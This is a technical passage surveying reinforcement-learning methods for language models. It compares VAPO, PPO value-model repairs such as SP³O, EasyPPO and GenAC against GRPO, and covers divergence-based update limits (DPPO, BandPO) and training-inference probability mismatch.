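Adapting λ to length gave almost the same average as $\lambda = 1$. However, Gong and colleagues set α to 0.2, four times VAPO's value. At that setting, the final reward reaches the first token of a long response with a weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. Their version therefore relies less on the value model than VAPO does. The result does not rule out a benefit at VAPO's setting or in longer responses.

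The same experiments partly support VAPO's case for value models. GRPO became unstable after about 400 steps, so the table gives its scores at that point. Both PPO versions remained stable to 600 steps.

Gong and colleagues also tried to rebuild VAPO, for which they found no public code. Their version, trained on Qwen3-4B, improved quickly but plateaued after about 200 steps. They suspect that entropy fell too fast. The imitation loss they included may have contributed, since it keeps raising the probability of responses the policy already writes, but no experiment isolated its effect. They got better results than with the rebuilt VAPO by keeping only its length-adaptive λ and using their own settings for everything else.

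VAPO also did poorly as a baseline in *EasyPPO*. Its best scores were 5.6 on programming and 54.9 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.9 and 64.1 for PPO, though it scored slightly higher on search tasks (40.4 compared with 39.5). The PPO baseline was much stronger than the one in the VAPO paper because it already included a value-model warm-up and $\lambda = 1$. The comparison also left out VAPO's imitation loss, used models with 9 billion parameters and had only one run per task.

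Neither team reproduced VAPO's original conditions, so their results cannot refute its score of 60 on Qwen2.5-32B. The results do suggest that VAPO's advantage does not carry over easily to other models and settings.

### Use in Seed1.5-Thinking

ByteDance used most of VAPO's techniques to train Seed1.5-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. Training began with SFT on 400,000 examples, a step the published VAPO runs did not include. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking*, starting from an SFT model rather than a pretrained one gives more readable text, fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and less harmful output.

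The reinforcement-learning stage used six of VAPO's seven changes and added DAPO's dynamic sampling. The report does not list the seventh change, group sampling, but dynamic sampling also requires several responses per prompt. Rewards came from verifiers for mathematics, science, programming and logic puzzles. For tasks such as creative writing and translation, they came from a reward model that represents human preferences. Some prompts combined both kinds of reward. ByteDance therefore applied VAPO's techniques well beyond competition mathematics.

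The finished model scored 86.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Human evaluators also preferred it overall on non-reasoning tasks, by 8% according to ByteDance. These results show that VAPO's techniques can work in a large production system after SFT, but not how much they contributed, because the two models also differed in their pretraining, data and rewards.

The type of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may matter. In a separate experiment, ByteDance fine-tuned a pretrained model on sampled responses that had passed a filter. Reinforcement learning then levelled off sooner and reached 54 on AIME, compared with 58 without this step.

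ByteDance also compared DAPO and VAPO on another mixture-of-experts model, with 150 billion parameters. After a limited number of steps, DAPO scored 73 and VAPO 79. The report concludes that Qwen2.5-32B is a good stand-in for larger models when developers compare algorithms, since VAPO led on both it and the larger model. This is the only comparison of the two algorithms on a second model that their developers have published, and the 6-point gap is smaller than the 10-point difference that can occur between runs, according to the same report.

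## Value models since VAPO: repairs, and when they are worth their cost

Early in a long response, VAPO's training signal comes almost entirely from its value model, so errors in the model's predictions directly affect the policy. In 2026, several teams investigated the causes of these errors. Another team studied when a value model improves results enough to be worth training.

### Flat predictions within a response

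In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on DAPO's mathematics problems and checked the value model's predictions against sampled outcomes. They cut each of 64 responses at 19 points, sampled 128 to 256 new continuations from each point, and counted the correct ones. The share of correct continuations often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the value model's prediction barely changed or moved in the wrong direction.

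During training, the value model got better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. VinePPO had reported a similar pattern, in which explained variance was high but the value model ranked possible next steps poorly.

The harm from flat predictions depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, advantages consist of changes in the prediction, so tokens in a flat stretch get little credit or blame from nearby changes. At $\lambda = 1$, which Li and colleagues used, flat predictions give all tokens of a response nearly the same advantage, much as GRPO does.

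They suggest two causes. One is the loss itself. Every token of a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average prediction over the $T$ tokens, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within the response. With predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31, of which 0.06 comes from the variation. A constant prediction of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25.

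This penalty can't cause flattening on its own, because the average loss is still lowest at the true values. Suppose a response starts with a 50% chance of success, and its first step changes this to 90% or 10% with equal probability. A constant prediction of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. Accurate predictions before and after the step add 0.04 through the variance term but reduce the first term from 0.25 to 0.13, so the total falls to 0.17. The penalty should matter mainly while the value model has not yet learned which steps lead to success.

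The other suggested cause is that neighbouring positions in a response produce similar gradients, because they share almost all their text and the value model represents them similarly. Thousands of near-identical updates then pull neighbouring predictions in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that gradients were less alike the further apart the positions were.

Their repair, SP³O, trains the value model at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. It adds a fourth point at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The policy update stays the same. At the three main points, the squared error of the predictions fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. The policies improved too, as these average accuracies show:

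| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, seven mathematics tests | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, six general reasoning tests | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, seven mathematics tests | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, six general reasoning tests | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

On mathematics, the gain over PPO shrinks from 8 points on the smaller model to 2 on the larger one, so the repair may help less for models of the size DAPO and VAPO used.

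Both the number and the position of the training points mattered. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6 on mathematics with three random points, slightly below ordinary PPO, and 44.7 with points at 20%, 50% and 80% of the response. Using fewer points limits the variance penalty wherever they fall, so the low score with random points suggests that spacing, or coverage of the end of the response, explains more of the gain than the number of points does. Removing the extra point at 95% lowered accuracy from 45.6 to 44.1 and raised a measure of repetition from 1.1 to 18.3.

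### Responses cut off at the length limit

*DAPO* found that leaving cut-off responses out of the policy's loss made training more stable. PPO also trains a value model, so anyone using it must decide whether to leave those responses out of the value model's loss too. *EasyPPO* proves that leaving them out of both losses changes what the policy learns to maximise.

The proof treats a whole response as one action. Let $C$ be the set of responses that finish within the limit, $p$ the probability of finishing, and $J_C$ the average reward of the responses that finish:

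$$p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y), \qquad J_C = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)\, R(y).$$

A value model that sees only finished responses learns to predict $J_C$. The quotient rule gives the gradient of $J_C$ with respect to the policy's parameters:

$$\nabla J_C = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) - \frac{J_C}{p}\sum_{y \in C} \nabla \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - J_C)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid y \in C\big].$$

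The right-hand side is also the average policy update when neither network is trained on cut-off responses and the value model predicts $J_C$. Training therefore maximises the reward of the responses that finish, but does not directly reward finishing.

Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its responses and gets 60% of those right, so it solves 54% of problems. Another finishes only 30% but gets 80% of those right, so it solves 24%. Training with both filters favours the second policy.

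If the value model does see cut-off responses, and these earn a reward of 0, its prediction becomes $pJ_C$. The average update is then

$$\nabla J_C + (1-p)\,J_C\,\nabla \log p.$$

The new term raises the probability of finishing. Its coefficient is 0.06 for the first policy and 0.56 for the second, so the incentive grows as cut-offs become more common. Without any filtering, the coefficient on the same scale would be $J_C$, which is 0.6 for the first policy and 0.8 for the second. Filtering only the policy's data therefore still gives too little incentive to finish, especially when cut-offs are rare.

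EasyPPO tested all three options on a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, using 200 programming problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When cut-off responses were filtered from both networks' data, the reward of finished responses rose, but the share of cut-offs approached 100%. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's data worked best, although cut-offs still jumped and reward fell near step 160.

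### Prompts with noisy rewards

The remaining instability led the team to look at how much each prompt affects the value model. If $h$ is the internal representation that feeds the value model's output layer, the expected squared size of that layer's gradient is

$$\|h\|^2\Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is the variance of the reward between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the predictions for two prompts are both wrong by 0.05, but the rewards have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.30. The bracket is 0.005 for the first prompt and 0.0925 for the second, about 18 times as large. The imbalance grows as the value model learns, because the error shrinks while the variance remains.

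EasyPPO divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of responses. In the example, the two brackets become 2 and 1.03. The division doesn't change the best prediction for each prompt, which is still its average reward. GRPO instead divides the policy's advantages by this standard deviation.

EasyPPO makes two other changes. It filters cut-off responses out of the policy's training data but keeps them for the value model, and it updates the value model on four minibatches instead of the whole batch at once. Training software limits the size of each gradient, so one extreme response can shrink the contributions of all the others in its minibatch. With four minibatches, this affects only a quarter of the batch. Smaller minibatches are noisier, though, and without the noise weighting, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting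 collapse.

The table gives the best validation scores from one run per method and task:

| Task | PPO | PPO with policy-only filtering | EasyPPO | EasyPPO's gain over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCS) | 12.90 | 13.91 | 14.82 | 1.92 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 64.06 | 60.73 | 65.52 | 1.46 |
| Search (seven datasets) | 39.48 | 41.74 | 43.22 | 3.74 |

The gain on AIME is less than half a problem. The team's main claim is about stability, which best scores don't measure because they leave out what happens later in a run. On the programming task, the team ran EasyPPO and PPO with policy-only filtering three times each, with different starting value models. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs with policy-only filtering did. This is weak evidence, because if both methods were equally likely to collapse, two collapses among six runs would both occur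 with policy-only filtering one time in five.

*EasyPPO* does not compare its method with GRPO or DAPO. Its noise weighting also needs several responses per prompt (16 or 32 in the paper), so it gives up one practical advantage of using a value model, that PPO can learn from a single response.

### Predictions in the wrong range

A value model's output layer can produce any number, even when rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues observed predictions well outside that range and fixed this by passing the raw output $z$ through an arctangent:

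$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big).$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, a raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, and an output of 1 becomes 0.75.

Each change was tested by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. This task was deliberately easy, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly full reward. With $\lambda = 0.99$, training was unstable until the predictions were bounded.

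Qi and colleagues also stopped whitening the advantages. When a policy solves nearly every problem, advantages should approach zero and updates should become small. If the advantages' standard deviation is 0.05, whitening scales it up to 1 and multiplies every estimation error by 20. In the small test, removing whitening gave a similar training reward and better accuracy on AIME 2025. The benefit was modest on a larger dataset, where training was still further from full reward.

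Their complete method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), trained the same small model on about 40,300 problems. It beat an earlier value-model recipe and Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. BPCO also beat Dr. GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, but only matched it when training started from the pretrained version. These comparisons used equal numbers of rollouts and did not count the resources used by the value model.

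*Start Classifying* (2026) takes another approach, in which the value model assigns probabilities to 101 intervals covering the range of possible rewards. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward, and PPO uses the average of the predicted distribution as the value. The paper calls this HL-Gauss PPO. It reports these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five mathematics contests:

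| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.6 | 40.7 |
| DAPO | 16.0 | 42.3 |
| PPO | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| PPO with 101 intervals, no smoothing | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 18.7 | 48.1 |

Without the bell curve, average accuracy was lower than with ordinary PPO, so the smoothing matters as well as the switch to intervals.

The improvement may come from better predictions on difficult problems. Researchers sampled 256 continuations from unfinished AIME solutions to estimate their chance of success. Where this estimate was below one half, the Brier score, which measures squared error, was 0.296 for the ordinary value model and 0.121 for the categorical one. Overestimating the chance of success makes the penalty for failure too large and the reward for success too small. The researchers also noted that HL-Gauss gave successes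 and failures advantages of about equal average size, but this is weaker evidence because an accurate value model would do so only if about half the responses succeeded.

The EasyPPO team's results only partly agree. HL-Gauss PPO scored lower than ordinary PPO on programming (10.4 against 12.9) and slightly lower on AIME (63.1 against 64.1), but higher on search (42.3 against 39.5), the only kind of task on which both teams found a gain.

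### Value models that reason, and smaller ones

A larger value model does not necessarily predict better. *Bringing Value Models Back* trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. The error was about the same at every size and varied considerably with the random seed.

They suggest that the problem is relying on a single pass through the network. Predicting whether a half-finished solution will succeed can require many steps of reasoning, each depending on the last, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Some value functions are P-complete, while a fixed-depth transformer can compute only functions in the complexity class TC⁰, which most theorists believe excludes P-complete problems. This result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not prove that predicting success on ordinary mathematics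 problems requires more than a single pass.

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) lets the value model write out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, since the chance of success depends on which model continues the solution. GPT-5 predicted poorly without training for this task, with a mean squared error of 0.129, while the trained 8-billion-parameter value model had an error of 0.051. Given eight possible next steps, the trained model picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary value model and 12.5% for chance.

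Better predictions led to a modest improvement in the policy. Across six mathematics tests, GenAC averaged 51.9, VC-PPO 50.4 and GRPO 50.2. Each GenAC iteration took about 2.1 times as much compute as a PPO iteration. GenAC needed fewer steps than the other methods, but the main results do not compare the methods at equal compute.

The same scaling experiment suggests that a smaller value model could save memory. If a value model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts as well as one with 14 billion, most of the larger model's memory is wasted. At 16 bytes per parameter, the small model needs about 10 GB, compared with 110 GB for a value model with 6.9 billion parameters. Asymmetric PPO (AsyPPO) uses such small value models, called mini-critics. The experiment kept the policy fixed, though, so it does not show that a small value model can stay accurate as the policy changes during training.

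Sequence-level PPO (SPPO) simplifies the prediction instead. Wei and colleagues describe it as using one value baseline for a whole response and one response per prompt. All tokens in a response then share an advantage, as in GRPO, but the baseline is a predicted value rather than a group average. VRPO deals with unreliable rewards by adding an information bottleneck. This restricts how much of the input can influence the value model's prediction, so that the model is less likely to fit the noise.

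### Showing the value model the answer

Developers discard the value model after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. According to *Le Critique*, from Mistral AI, this is safe as long as the information, like any baseline, does not depend on the token being judged. A reference answer meets this condition because it exists before the policy writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt, and their rewards, also meet it. The rest of the current response and its final reward do not, because they can depend on that token.

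The Mistral team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with $\lambda = 1$, so the extra information given to the value model could affect the policy only by reducing noise. The extra information raised the training reward in all four experiments, each repeated two or three times. The largest gain came on Sudoku, where the value model saw the solved grid. Without the solution, the value model would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid was still correct.

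In a task about predicting what programs do, the value model was given three other responses and their rewards instead of an answer. It did better than both a group baseline and an ordinary value model, which did slightly worse than the group baseline. The paper also proposes TETHER, which mixes the group average with the value model's prediction and gives the value model more weight when it predicts rewards well.

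On mathematics, the benefit is less certain. Wei and colleagues gave their value model the reference answer and a solution. At the last token of a response, it explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary value model, but near the start the two explained almost the same share. The policies trained with the two kinds of value model had average test scores within 0.3 points of each other. This is likely because a reference answer helps most when the response has nearly reached its own answer, and few important choices remain by then.

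Qi and colleagues found that the reference answer sped up learning and improved AIME accuracy when they trained on 40,300 problems. With only 1,460 problems, accuracy peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. When a judge scored open-ended responses against written criteria, showing those criteria to the value model improved its predictions but not the policy.

### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

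Comparisons between value models and group baselines usually use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO maximised the same policy objective and differed only in how they computed advantages. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO up to 16. For PPO, the researchers also varied α in VAPO's length-adaptive λ. A larger α gives the final reward more weight and makes the policy rely less on the value model.

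In the mathematics runs, Qwen2.5-3B wrote responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, Qwen3.5-4B operated a computer through text commands, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per task. The table gives average test scores:

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
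| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO did better than GRPO with few rollouts per update, but this advantage disappeared at the largest batch sizes. On mathematics, GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ and matched the PPO versions that relied less on the value model. On the longer terminal tasks, GRPO needed 2,048 rollouts per update to match PPO.

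The compute comparison follows the same pattern. On terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 rollouts per update took an estimated 91 GPU-hours and scored 33.8. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of value pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of those hours to one run would bring its total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

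### How noise and bias produce the crossover

Wei and colleagues explain these results through the direction of the gradient, because modern optimisers largely ignore its size. They describe each method with two numbers. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so 1 means that the two point the same way. The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from a single rollout divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With $B$ rollouts per update, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately

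$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches reduce the effect of noise, but they cannot raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000:

| Rollouts per update | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

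In this example, the two methods are equal at about 5,700 rollouts. PPO's value model reduces noise, which matters most in small batches. But bootstrapping from an imperfect value model biases the gradient, and more rollouts don't correct this. A larger α reduces the bias.

The researchers checked this account on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. The formula's predictions were typically within 0.003 of the measured cosine for the robot and 0.015 for the pendulum. As robot episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032.

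This rise helps explain why GRPO needs more rollouts per update to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. On the pendulum task with 5-action episodes, GRPO outperformed PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ starting at 4 rollouts per update. It needed 256 rollouts to do so with 25 actions, and 65,536 with 200.

The evidence from language models is more limited. Both models were small, and each terminal setting had only one training run, so the reported error bars reflect repeated testing of the same trained model. PPO's value model also received the grading tests and the target state of the computer. Wei and colleagues checked the effect of this information only on mathematics, so it may have contributed to PPO's lead on terminal tasks.

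GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage in small batches. With 16 responses per task, a terminal batch of 128 rollouts covered only eight tasks, and the researchers did not use dynamic sampling to replace tasks whose responses all earned the same reward. They also used the same learning rate at every batch size, although a higher rate can often work with larger batches.

### What this implies for VAPO's α

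VAPO set α to 0.05, half the lowest value that Wei and colleagues tested, so any conclusion about VAPO's setting is an inference from their results. At $\alpha = 0.1$, GRPO finished ahead of PPO in six of seven settings and tied with it in the other. On mathematics, PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ scored higher than GRPO at up to 64 rollouts per update, slightly lower at 256, and 2 points lower at 1,024. VAPO used 512 rollouts per update.

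If the trend continues below 0.1, VAPO's setting should lose its advantage sooner as batches grow, and a larger α would be safer for developers who can generate many rollouts. But VAPO's responses were much longer than 4,096 tokens, and the value model helps more on longer tasks. VAPO's imitation loss also gives early tokens a signal that does not pass through the value model. These results are therefore consistent with VAPO's lead over DAPO at 512 rollouts, but that lead may not hold for larger updates.

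Later teams have generally relied less on the value model. Qi and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token of a long response, compared with two billionths in VAPO. They found that this setting led to faster learning than $\lambda = 1$ and less overfitting than a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99. The experiments in *EasyPPO* and *Le Critique* used $\lambda = 1$, and *Start Classifying* reports that $\lambda = 1$ worked best for the policy.

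### The case for each approach

A value model is most attractive when rollouts are expensive. A terminal task can take tens of thousands of tokens and still end in a single pass or fail. In the terminal runs by Wei and colleagues, generating text took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. Sandboxes, outside tools and language-model judges can add to the cost. A value model estimates where in a rollout the chance of success changed, which can provide more information from each rollout. It also allows training on one response per prompt, so an update doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group.

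One advantage of a group baseline is simplicity. GRPO does not train a second network, which saves memory and avoids value pretraining and a separate learning rate for a value model. It computes its baseline from observed rewards, so the flattened or out-of-range predictions described above cannot affect it.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the bias caused by poor value predictions, but every token's advantage then includes the random variation of everything that follows. To isolate the effect of a single step, PPO has to rely on predicted changes in value, which ordinary value models estimate badly. The argument for assigning credit to individual steps therefore depends on repairs such as SP³O and GenAC working beyond the few models on which they were tested.

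In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues found little difference between $\lambda = 1$ and light bootstrapping with $\alpha = 1.5$. Much of a value model's benefit may therefore come from making the baseline less noisy rather than from assigning precise credit to each step. If so, developers can keep most of the benefit without relying heavily on the value model's predictions.

### Who trains with a value model in 2026

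Value models have returned mainly in training for long tasks. T1 uses one for terminal tasks. Single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO), published in July 2026, samples one response per prompt and updates the policy while other responses are still in progress. Qi and colleagues report that SAO gives the value model extra updates and freezes its attention layers to help it keep up with the policy. SAO uses 128 rollouts per update for mathematics and programming, within the range where Wei and colleagues generally found PPO ahead.

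JustRL-II uses a value model to train small language models on reasoning of up to 128,000 tokens. According to *EasyPPO*, JustRL-II leaves length penalties out of the rewards that its value model learns to predict. *EasyPPO* also lists SWE-2, which the coding-agent company Cognition introduced in September 2026, as a value-model method that reweights the policy's baselines by response length.

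## Instability in the policy update

Replacing the value model with a group baseline, as GRPO does, removes the failures that the value model causes. But GRPO runs still collapse, and so do PPO runs with a sound value model. The remaining causes are in the policy update.

### What the probability ratio misses

PPO clips the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability under the sampling policy. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, so clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, although only a thousandth of the total probability has moved. If training lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. PPO can therefore keep lowering it, although almost a fifth of the total probability has already moved to other tokens.

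Total variation measures the amount of probability that has moved. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities at one position. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the probability ratio $\rho$:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big].$$

Total variation is an average over tokens drawn from the sampling policy $\mu$. PPO checks only the sampled token, so in effect it limits a one-sample estimate of that average. Suppose the probability of a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and that of one other token rises from 0.01 to 0.20. The total variation is 0.19, but the estimate is 0.10 if the common token is drawn and 9.5 if the other is drawn.

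Rare tokens come up often enough for this to matter. Yao and colleagues found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of the tokens Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base generated.

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that supports limiting total variation. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the total variation is at most $D$ at each of a response's $T$ positions. The true improvement in average reward is at least the improvement that the token-by-token objective predicts, minus $2T(T-1)D^2$. For 1,000 tokens, even a $D$ of 0.001 makes the subtracted term about 2, which is the difference between the best and worst possible rewards. Developers use limits more than 100 times looser, so the bound is a reason to limit total variation but does not guarantee improvement in practice.

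### Limits based on divergence

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which changes PPO's test for when the policy has moved too far from the sampling policy. As in PPO, only updates that would move it further away lose their gradient. In its simplest form, DPPO drops the gradient of these updates when the sampled token's probability has shifted by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.15. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

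Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, keep PPO's clipping but calculate separate limits for each token from a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence. The change in one token's probability that costs the least divergence scales all the other tokens by the same factor. A token that starts at probability $p$ can therefore move to any $q$ for which

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \delta.$$

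The table shows how far each method lets a token's probability move before its gradient disappears:

| Starting probability | PPO, ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO, shift of up to 0.15 | BandPO, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0 to 0.151 | 0 to 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

Li and colleagues compared BandPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus DAPO's clip-higher, repeating each experiment three times. The scores are average accuracies on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

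| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with clip-higher | GRPO with BandPO's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO, but almost none of them were unlikely tokens that the update would have made more likely. Entropy settled at about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with GRPO. Loosening BandPO's limits for likely tokens to match clip-higher lowered the average score on all four models, so the tighter limits on those tokens also seem to help.

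### Evidence that the update needs a limit

Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping unnecessary in short runs with few gradient steps. Qi and colleagues tested whether updates need a limit, using the 1,460 solvable problems described earlier. Two policy-gradient methods with no limit on the update collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO reached nearly full reward.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize an otherwise unrestricted run. It was enough to block updates on tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. These harmful updates made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, the run collapsed. However, a fall of more than 0.5 always takes the ratio below 0.5, where ordinary clipping would also block the update. The test supports having a limit but does not show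 that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit.

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with clipping removed only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower clipping limits for these tokens made learning faster and kept it stable. Removing only the upper limit, an extreme form of clip-higher, kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning fastest at first, but entropy then collapsed.

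In larger runs with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clip-higher and remained stable. In training on open-ended requests, it also raised reward-model scores faster than GRPO did, though higher scores do not necessarily mean better responses.

DPPO still switches a token's gradient off abruptly, and it does nothing to bring back a token that has gone too far. Yao and colleagues replace the switch with a smooth weight:

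$$w = 1 \mp \frac{|\pi - \mu|}{\delta}.$$

Here $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the sampled token's current and original probabilities. The sign is minus if the update would move them further apart and plus if it would bring them closer. With $\delta = 0.15$, a shift of 0.075 halves the push away from the original probability, and a shift of 0.30 reverses it. The paper gives 12.5 as the threshold in its experiments. This can't be $\delta$ in the formula, because a probability can't shift by more than 1, so the weight would never fall below 0.92. It is probably a coefficient on another scale.

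This method, DRPO, matched or beat the best alternative in all six of Yao and colleagues' settings. An objective with no limit also did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three, so a limit is the safer choice. With Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy without a limit fell from 25% to 17% during training.

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) refines the test for whether an update moves the policy away from the sampling policy. Suppose training has raised one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.80 and another's from 0.10 to 0.12. Reinforcing the second token moves its ratio further from 1, but it also takes probability from the first, which brings the whole distribution closer to the sampling policy. The new test predicts the change in the whole distribution, and the method improved on DPPO in four settings. However, in batches of 1,024 responses, about 1,435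 tokens were beyond the limit, and the old and new tests disagreed on only 82 of them. Of the updates that the new test then allowed, 34.2% increased the divergence, compared with 36.9% for the old test.

DPPO, DRPO and the predictive test come from overlapping teams that used much the same data and software. BandPO offers independent support for limits that depend on a token's probability, but it beat clip-higher by only 1 to 3 points.

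### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Clipping requires the exact probability with which the policy sampled each token. Inference engines such as vLLM generate the responses, but they compute slightly different probabilities than the training software does, even with the same weights. Even fresh rollouts therefore come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained.

The difference comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, while adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. The two engines group their additions differently, and an inference engine's grouping may depend on how many responses it handles at once.

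*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured these differences in Qwen3-1.7B. The average was tiny, but for some tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one sentence written by Qwen3-8B, the inference engine gave the highest probability to the word "that", while the training software gave it to a colon and a line break.

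### The zero-mismatch experiment

It is hard to tell whether mismatch caused a collapse, because old data, clipping and a poor learning rate can produce similar symptoms. The same paper isolates the effect of mismatch with VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's own model code and adds numbers in a fixed order. VeXact is slower than ordinary engines, but its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

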